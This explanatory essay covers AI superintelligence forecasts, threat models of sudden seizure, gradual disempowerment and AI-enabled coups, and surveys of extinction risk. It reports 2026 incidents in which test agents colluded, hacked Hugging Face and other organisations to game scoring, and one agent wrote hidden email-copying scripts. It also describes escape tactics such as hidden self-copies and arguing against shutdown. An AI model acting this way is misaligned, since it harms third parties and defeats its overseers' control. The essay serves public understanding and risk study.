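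Both trends are uncertain. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the figures, notes the company's warning that this choice may have changed as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if researchers now hand over harder work, but overstate it if researchers have learnt which jobs suit an agent. Researchers also told OpenAI that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people. One believed he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

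### What the current forecasts are about

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates forward because of a report on Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

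The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, responded within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, the most confident of them had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also admit that their models had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as it apparently had by November. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also underestimated the speed-up, expecting only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

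A forecast is not very stable if one report, much of it secret, moves it by a year or more. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. They did try several methods, and the simpler ones gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But these methods are not independent, since most extend recent trends that could all flatten together.

Forecasters mean different things by the event they are dating, as the table shows.

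| Source of the date | What would arrive | When | Condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them than the best human team | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
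| Mowshowitz | The superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Would be surprised if nothing close came by the end of 2028 without a slowdown |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | "Early versions of true superintelligence" | Perhaps a couple of years from February 2026 | On the current trajectory; he said he could be wrong |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | "Powerful AI" with the ability of a Nobel prizewinner in its field | As early as 2026 | The earliest date, not the most likely one |
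| A survey of AI researchers | Unaided machines that outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

Mowshowitz's forecast is from his *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), and Altman's is from The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026). Amodei's forecast and the survey appear in MIT Technology Review Insights' *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), which the chip designer Arm sponsored.

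Lifland and colleagues' date for an AI researcher and the survey's date for the automation of every task could both be right, because a system could automate AI research years before it could repair a roof. The survey's results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median date was 2047 when the organisers asked about every task but 2116 when they asked about every occupation, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

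The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do well in examinations and programming, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. A superhuman AI researcher with no robot would not count. Someone who expects such a researcher in 2027 might therefore forecast a date several years later on Metaculus without contradiction.

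Altman said that superintelligence would at some point do better research than the best scientists, which implies that an early version might not. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", but gave no year.

Definitions explain only part of the gap. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project use the same definition of an AI researcher and the same report, but still disagree about 2027. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, denies that there is any risk of superintelligence coming. A deliberate slowdown would also make most of the early dates wrong, even if forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

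### Reasons to expect a longer wait

LeCun has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is about reliability. A model writes its answer in small pieces, and if each piece has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of n pieces stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 pieces then has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 5,000 pieces has less than a 1% chance. If the model notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the chance for 5,000 pieces rises to about 61%. Current models check and revise their work, and the growth of METR's horizons suggests that they have become better at it, though Naam's figures suggest that they still leave many mistakes uncorrected.

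LeCun also thinks that text is too poor a source for machines to learn from. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as a large language model has read, and concludes that machines will have to learn how the world works from video and experience. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of what reaches the eye repeats what it saw a moment before, and children who are born blind also become intelligent. His conclusion could still be right for robots, which have improved much more slowly than chatbots. The limits of text are less of an obstacle for an AI that does AI research, because that work involves mainly text, code and test results.

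A related argument is that models do not learn on the job. A new employee improves for months by absorbing corrections, whereas a model largely starts afresh with each task. In 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave this as his main reason for expecting a longer wait, and guessed 2032 for AI that learns at work as easily as a person. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's change of mind does not refute his earlier argument. Developers can give models notes from earlier work and train new versions every few months, but it is unclear whether this is equivalent to learning on the job.

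Progress has also depended on rapid growth in chips, electricity and money, which cannot continue indefinitely. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. They expected electricity and the supply of chips to be the tightest limits. Using AI is also expensive. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September.

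These limits give little reason to rule out superintelligence in the next few years, while the supply is still growing. But if it has not arrived by the early 2030s, computing power will probably grow more slowly, and the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given year may fall. One can therefore consistently think that it could come within four years and that it could take forty. Better methods might make up for this slowdown, but they are harder to forecast than the construction of power stations.

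### From AGI to superintelligence

People often treat forecasts of AGI as forecasts of superintelligence, although superintelligence may come anywhere from months to decades after AGI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and, 16 years later, a "singularity" in 2045, when people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Lifland and colleagues think that AI better than top experts at virtually everything could follow a superhuman AI researcher within months. That level of ability is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

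Some forecasters expect AI systems that do AI research to speed up their own improvement, but slow experiments or harder problems could stretch the time between human-level AI and superintelligence to years. That time would also differ between fields. A machine might far surpass people in mathematics but stay near the human level in drug trials, law and other work that is slow or badly measured.

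Whether superintelligence is a near-term prospect can depend on the length of this gap. Suppose two people both expect AGI in 2031. One expects superintelligence a year later, about six years from now, while the other accepts Kurzweil's interval and doesn't expect it until 2047.

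## How superior machines could cause a catastrophe

A superintelligence would begin as a program on somebody's computers, whether it arrived in 2032 or 2047. People would still own the buildings, supply the electricity and command the police. To harm humanity, the program would have to gain power outside those computers, or people would have to give it some. Turing said in 1951 that machines would outstrip human powers and take control, but he did not explain how they would get that control.

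Later writers have supplied different accounts of how superior machines could cause a catastrophe. Some describe a machine that seizes control suddenly. Others expect people to hand over control gradually, and still others fear that a small group will use machines to dominate or destroy everyone else.

### A sudden seizure of control

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue for the sudden version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "it" in the title is a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. They argue that training would give such a machine aims that nobody chose, and that it would use the world's land, energy and materials to pursue those aims rather than to keep people alive.

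The book includes a story about a model called Sable, which conceals its plans from its developers, copies itself onto other computers, acquires money and recruits helpers who do not know whom they are working for. Later it starts a pandemic, and people give it more and more computing power because they need its help to find treatments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect real events to go differently, since nobody can foresee the moves of a cleverer opponent. For example, a beginner playing against the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

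However, chess players start with equal forces, while people and machines would not. A grandmaster who begins with an extra queen can beat the best engine in a slow game. People would begin with all the factories, armies and power stations. The comparison gives a good reason to expect surprises, but it does not show that intelligence can overcome any disadvantage.

Speed might make up for some of a machine's disadvantages. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than nerve cells fire. A single thought takes a great many of these operations, so a machine would not think ten million times faster than a person. The advantage would be greatest in fields such as hacking and finance, where a plan needs little physical work.

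Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would get only one try. Developers can test a model only while it is too weak to overpower them, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure here might kill everyone.

This argument is strongest if machines improve within weeks. If their abilities grow over ten years, weaker systems will probably attempt some of the same things and fail, and people can study those failures.

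### Handing over control piece by piece

Butler imagined people who became dependent on machines through many sensible decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain a similar process in economic terms. They argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also, less visibly, because these institutions cannot function without human work. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a motive to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If machines did the work, the state would lose that motive.

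In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger while labour's share falls to 6%. Total pay would be the same as before, but people who live on their wages would command only 6% of what the economy produces, and they would have to bid against much richer buyers for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss of influence relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer afford what they need to live.

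People might see this coming and still find it hard to stop. A company whose managers review every decision could lose its customers to a rival whose machines decide immediately. Students would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, leaving fewer people able to take those jobs back. Companies that profited from automation could spend some of the money on influencing voters and governments. Every machine in this account might do exactly what its owner wants, so better ways to align individual systems would not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

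Some people who do no work already have political influence. Pensioners vote, and governments take care not to offend them. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, although it was one long before it found oil. In several other oil states, where rulers depend little on taxes, citizens have little say in government. These cases suggest that people lose influence over a government when they lose economic importance, but that strong institutions can survive this loss, at least while the government still needs human officials and police.

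The argument also assumes that machines will eventually replace people in almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If machines still needed human help in even a few essential jobs, the people who did those jobs could bargain, as dockers and air traffic controllers do now.

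### People who use machines to dominate or destroy

In 1950 Wiener mainly feared people who would use machines to control everyone else. Would-be dictators have always needed helpers, and the helpers sometimes refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, troops did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that obedient machines could do the work of soldiers and officials. They worry most about heads of governments and AI companies, who might keep the best systems for themselves or order engineers to build secret loyalties into them.

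This danger requires machines that do what their masters intend. Progress against misalignment would therefore not remove it, and might make it worse.

Someone who wants only to destroy needs less than someone who wants to rule, because he doesn't have to govern afterwards. He also doesn't have to wait for companies and governments to adopt AI. Revisiting the argument of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers. They think the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. A program that finds flaws in software helps both, since a company can run it first and repair what it finds. Defence against disease may be slower, because new vaccines must go through trials and production.

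| Route | What it needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure | A machine with a lasting wrong aim, the skill to gain power unnoticed, and a way to keep electricity and factories running | Early detection, or the machine's need for human labour |
| Gradual handover | Machines that replace people in nearly all work, and competition that punishes anyone who holds back | Rules that bind all competitors, widely shared ownership, or essential work that machines cannot do |
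| Use by people | Obedient machines and a large lead over everyone else | Equally good machines for defenders, and limits on any one person's authority over them |

### The break-ins of 2026

No known catastrophe has happened by any of these routes. But several incidents in 2026 tested how well AI companies can contain their own models.

The largest incident began when OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in July. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. The designers had not realised that some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its servers.

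OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand still joined in quickly.

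Two details fit poorly with the usual picture of a scheming machine. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in the test, because the results would help the others. The bottle machine that protects itself from being switched off is a bad model for this behaviour, though copies that cooperate so readily could be harder to contain. The agents also wasted much of their effort. They worked out within hours how to produce the answers the test required, but spent days trying to defeat a further check that OpenAI had never put in place.

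On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more cases of misbehaviour that METR had documented across all the major AI companies.

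These incidents show that companies could not reliably contain models they already knew to be skilled at hacking. OpenAI was also slow to notice, detecting suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Russell says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

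Commentators disagree about how much to blame the machines. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to describing the agents as a civilisation with feelings and martyrs, and notes that OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may build the company's defence for it. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating.

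The two explanations are compatible. Better security would have contained the agents, and better training might have stopped them from trying to escape. Calling the incident negligence settles who should be held responsible, but a company that was careless with these agents may also be careless with more capable ones.

None of this is evidence that machines would exterminate people. The agents were pursuing a test score, they ran on OpenAI's computers, and no investigator has reported a plan to take lasting control of anything. It also does not show that the agents would have refrained from something worse. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely for much of the reading on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable.

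The incidents have continued on a smaller scale. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The company suspected, but was not sure, that safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions had caused the behaviour.

A United Nations scientific panel that reported in September defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July break-in met that definition for several days, but it did not meet the stricter one in the International AI Safety Report because people regained control.

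### Switching the machine off

In his radio talk, Turing conceded that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Something like this happened in July, when the attack faded after a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on the 12th, then stopped when Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why so many runs ended together, so it isn't clear that anybody stopped them on purpose.

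As Wiener warned, an off switch is useless if a fast machine does its damage before people know to use it. The machine may also have copied itself elsewhere. If a model has made 100 hidden copies of itself and searchers have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

People who depend on a machine could be unwilling to turn it off, even if the off switch works. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and delayed hospital appointments. The outage came from one product, and engineers knew how to repair it. If AI systems ran payments, power grids and food deliveries, officials who suspected a fault would have to decide whether to shut the systems down, which would cause an immediate crisis, or leave them running and risk a later one.

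A machine might also talk people out of shutting it down. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a machine could try its arguments on thousands of people, and would need to convince only one who had the right access. Many others would have reasons to keep it running, including those whose jobs depended on it and those who regarded it as a friend.

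Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a system that has a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would cost the company $200 billion, its expected annual loss is $2 billion, so it profits by leaving the system on. If the disaster would cost the world $5 trillion, the expected annual loss to everyone is $50 billion, and the world would be better off without the system. A company that took the wider loss seriously might still expect that, if it turned the system off, a rival would win its customers and run the same risk.

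There are also good reasons to think people could switch off a dangerous machine. Capable models are large. Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, as much as the working memory of 50 ordinary laptops, and the strongest models run in data centres that use a lot of power. A stolen copy would need expensive chips that somebody would be paying for. Companies can separately cancel passwords, block network connections and cut electricity, so a machine would have to get past several barriers.

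A superintelligent machine would also need people. Technicians replace failed parts, and thousands of firms supply chips, fuel and cooling equipment. Until robots can do all of this, a machine that killed its human helpers would soon stop working. This gives people considerable protection against sudden extermination in the next few years, but less against a machine that leaves them alive and makes itself indispensable, because it would need them less over time while they came to rely on it more.

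### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most accounts of catastrophe go wrong at the first step, where they infer power from capability. They divide intelligence into capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning how far it can change its surroundings. A chess engine is far better at chess than its owner but has no power over him. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that control will remain "primarily in the hands of people and organizations", and that a growing share of human work will be supervising AI.

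The argument rests on an account of how technology spreads. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws then change to accommodate them. Each stage can happen only so fast. American air traffic control still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of delaying modernisation are well known. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the models came out.

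Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI helps or harms only when people put it to use, society has many opportunities to intervene. Employers can decide what a system can access, insurers and courts can make carelessness expensive, and regulators can demand evidence before a system runs a hospital or a power station. Engineers can add monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers, which halt a system when it goes outside set limits. All of these are outside the machine, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For that reason, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect even self-improving AI to lead to the kind of superintelligence that others fear.

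They expect AI to have large effects on work, do not claim it will be harmless, and point out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers.

Their critics question whether all these controls will hold. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to remove many obstacles to adoption. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks how normal a technology can be if it takes over most of the decisions of Apple's chief executive, as Narayanan appears to expect. Kulveit and colleagues challenge the controls most directly, because they believe competition will put companies that keep people in charge at a disadvantage. A rule that applies to every company in a country would remove that disadvantage there, as aviation rules stop airlines from competing by skipping inspections. But no regulator has similar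 authority over rival states.

The July break-in fits poorly with two parts of the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, but these agents attacked another company while their developer was still testing them. Nobody had given the agents power over Hugging Face's servers either. They gained it by using their capability against weak barriers, so the distinction between capability and power offers protection only where the barriers are strong.

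Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2026 with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. A year earlier they had written that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard and required no scientific breakthroughs. They remain cautiously optimistic, but now say that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

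That is a reasonable change of mind, and it leaves them closer to the pessimists than the titles suggest. Both sides now think that future agents could escape today's controls, but they disagree about whether controls can improve fast enough to prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI learns to improve itself without human help.

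### Whether AI could kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, has examined the last step separately. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and his colleagues asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate. Vermeer came to the subject somewhat sceptical, and writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

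The team found that causing human extinction would be possible but extremely difficult. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause it, and pandemics a bigger threat. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, some on remote islands or in other places outsiders rarely visit.

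According to the study, an AI system could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the physical systems that could bring it about, could persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and could keep itself running after they were gone. Today's systems lack at least the last of these abilities. The Sociable notes in its account of the study that they could still do great damage if people gave them harmful instructions, access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions.

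In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that raises awareness of such dangers, argues that RAND looked at events in the wrong order. It thinks a machine would take control first and could then kill the survivors over centuries, using people to do much of the work, as human rulers have done in past genocides. This is a fair reply to the point about remote islands, but it assumes that the machine would seize control, and the whole argument now depends on proving that.

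RAND's first requirement may also be too strict. People have driven many species to extinction without aiming to, usually by taking over their habitats. In the accounts of Yudkowsky and Soares and of Kulveit and colleagues, people die because machines use resources that people need, so a machine would not have to kill anyone deliberately. RAND also studied dangers that people already understand, which is a sensible way to get definite answers, but a superintelligence might invent others.

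Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. If 800,000 people survived under the permanent control of machines, with no prospect of recovery, humanity would not be extinct under the definition in RAND's study, but it would have lost nearly all of the long-term potential that Ord uses to define existential catastrophe.

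## How likely experts think it is

The best-known surveys of AI researchers combine human extinction and a permanent loss of human power into a single outcome. About half of those who answered the latest survey gave it at least a 10% chance. In the previous survey, answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

### What the percentages mean

A probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, because there are no past takeovers by superintelligent machines to count. A researcher who says 10% is about as confident that one will happen as she would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. By contrast, an insurer who gives a house a 0.3% chance of burning down this year has counted fires in similar houses.

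People can't check a forecast of extinction the way they can check a weather forecaster's probabilities, by seeing whether it rains on about 70% of the days for which he said 70%. If humanity survives, a researcher who put the risk at 10% may still have been right, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that either outcome can occur even if people judged it unlikely.

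Two estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome over the same period. A 10% chance of extinction at any time in the future is a much milder forecast than a 10% chance in the next ten years. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the total risk over seven decades would be about 52%.

### Why some reports say 5% and others 10%

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 of them, about 15% of those invited.

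The general question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it in 2023.

AI Impacts gave other respondents, chosen at random, a narrower version of the question. The median was 10% for catastrophes that result from people's inability to control AI, compared with 5% for AI catastrophes of any kind, even though the broader category includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the danger more vivid. A version limited to the next 100 years had a median of 5%, the same as the version with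 no time limit.

The latest survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

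The figures of 5% and 10% are therefore answers to the same question, asked about a year apart. The rise looks larger than it was because people usually answer in round numbers. Suppose nine researchers say 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 90%. The median (the middle answer) is 5%, and the mean is 18%. If one of the 5% answers changes to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only to 18.6%. In the actual survey, with all three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a slightly different group might have produced a median of 5% again. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question.

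Popular accounts often make the outcome sound worse than the survey question did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In November 2026, MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW that the median view was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". He had the right number, but respondents could also have been thinking of a future in which people survive without power. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how they divided their percentages between extinction and disempowerment.

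### How far to trust the surveys

Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation to the 2023 survey mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence against such a bias comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the result cannot be due to respondents with a particular interest in the subject, who made up only about a tenth of the total.

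These checks make a serious bias unlikely in the 2023 survey, but the response rate fell to about 10% in the next one. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to find people to survey. The answers also date from 2024, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere.

A volunteer audience can answer very differently. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60% before the speakers began. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and the organisers had added the condition that AI development would continue unimpeded.

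The format of the question may affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. In a 2023 study that Grace discusses, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to estimate the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

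Grace doubts that the researchers in her surveys meant probabilities as low as one in several million, because many of them answered 10% or 50%, and people who had thought longer about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. She also knows of only one study that found this effect of question format. Still, if changing the format can move an estimate that far, the estimate cannot rest on much calculation.

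*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question. The figure in the title matches the human median, but the models were trained on human writing, which includes many discussions of this question, so they cannot count as 241 further experts.

A person can also give a danger a 10% chance without making it their main worry. In the 2024 survey, 46% of researchers thought that a powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 83% said the same about the spread of false information. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

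None of the three versions was specifically about the next ten years. The surveys show that many AI researchers take the possibility of an eventual catastrophe seriously, but not how many expect one soon.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Survey respondents did not have to explain their answers, but in 2021 Carlsmith explained his own estimate by giving a probability to each step of his argument about AI systems that can plan and are skilled at gaining power. Each probability applies only if all the earlier steps have happened. The table's other columns show how the results change if each of the first five probabilities is ten percentage points lower or higher.

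| Step, by 2070 | Ten points lower | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power but still look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
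| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **1.8%** | **5.1%** | **12%** |

Few people could say why the third step should have a 40% chance rather than 50%, but small changes like this make the total nearly seven times higher in the last column than in the first.

Carlsmith also asked outside reviewers for their own figures. Thorstad, who later wrote the critique of the singularity hypothesis, put the total at 0.00002%, and Soares, who now leads MIRI, put it at more than 77%. Dividing the question into steps did not produce agreement, but it showed where the reviewers differed.

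Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce estimates that are too low, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver described six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of clearing each hurdle gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

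The mistake is to judge the later steps as they look today, without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Anyone who had seen Trump get past three stages would have realised he was a stronger candidate than Silver assumed and raised his chances at the fourth. In Carlsmith's argument, if AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards have failed, so the next ones may be weak too. People are also reluctant to say 99% even when a step is nearly certain. Someone who splits an argument into ten steps and gives each 90% ends up with only 35% for the whole argument.

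The multiplication is correct, however, provided that each figure takes account of the earlier steps. An earlier step might also make the next one less likely, for example if huge damage frightened governments into acting. The same method can exaggerate the danger if someone lists everything that has to go right. Suppose humanity will be safe only if developers notice that a system is misaligned, find a way to correct it and persuade their rivals to do the same. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance of safety is about 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of disaster. A sensible check is to estimate the danger both ways and find out why the answers differ.

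In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Most of the change in the table's last column would have been enough to reach that figure, so he need not have changed his mind dramatically about any one step.

### When sceptics and worried experts talked

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why estimates differ so much. In its 2022 tournament, the median specialist in AI risk gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting world events over months or a few years, gave 0.38%.

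The two groups may have disagreed because they had never heard each other's best arguments. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute therefore chose 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and had them spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing.

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
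|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times as high at the end. Both groups could explain the other side's position, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. They also expected fairly similar things to happen by 2030. If those things happen, both sides could keep their opinions, so a few more years of evidence may not settle the disagreement.

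The most useful short-term question they found was whether a testing organisation such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even answering it would have closed only a small part of the gap.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the argument was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence before predicting anything so unusual within a lifetime. The concerned group thought that machines able to outperform people would be reason enough to expect it.

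The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they cannot represent expert opinion, and they held these discussions in 2023. But their answers suggest that a person's estimate of the threat depends at least as much on when they expect superintelligence as on whether they think it would be dangerous.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, explicitly assumed rapid progress. The median expert thought that if AI advances rapidly by 2030, there is a 10% chance it will cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of all people within five years. That would be worse than any war in history but could leave over seven billion people alive, so the forecast is not an estimate of the risk of extinction.

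### Estimates by name

In September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, individual estimates attracted much more attention than the surveys. The table includes Carlsmith's and Thorstad's estimates for comparison.

| Person | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years | 70%, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
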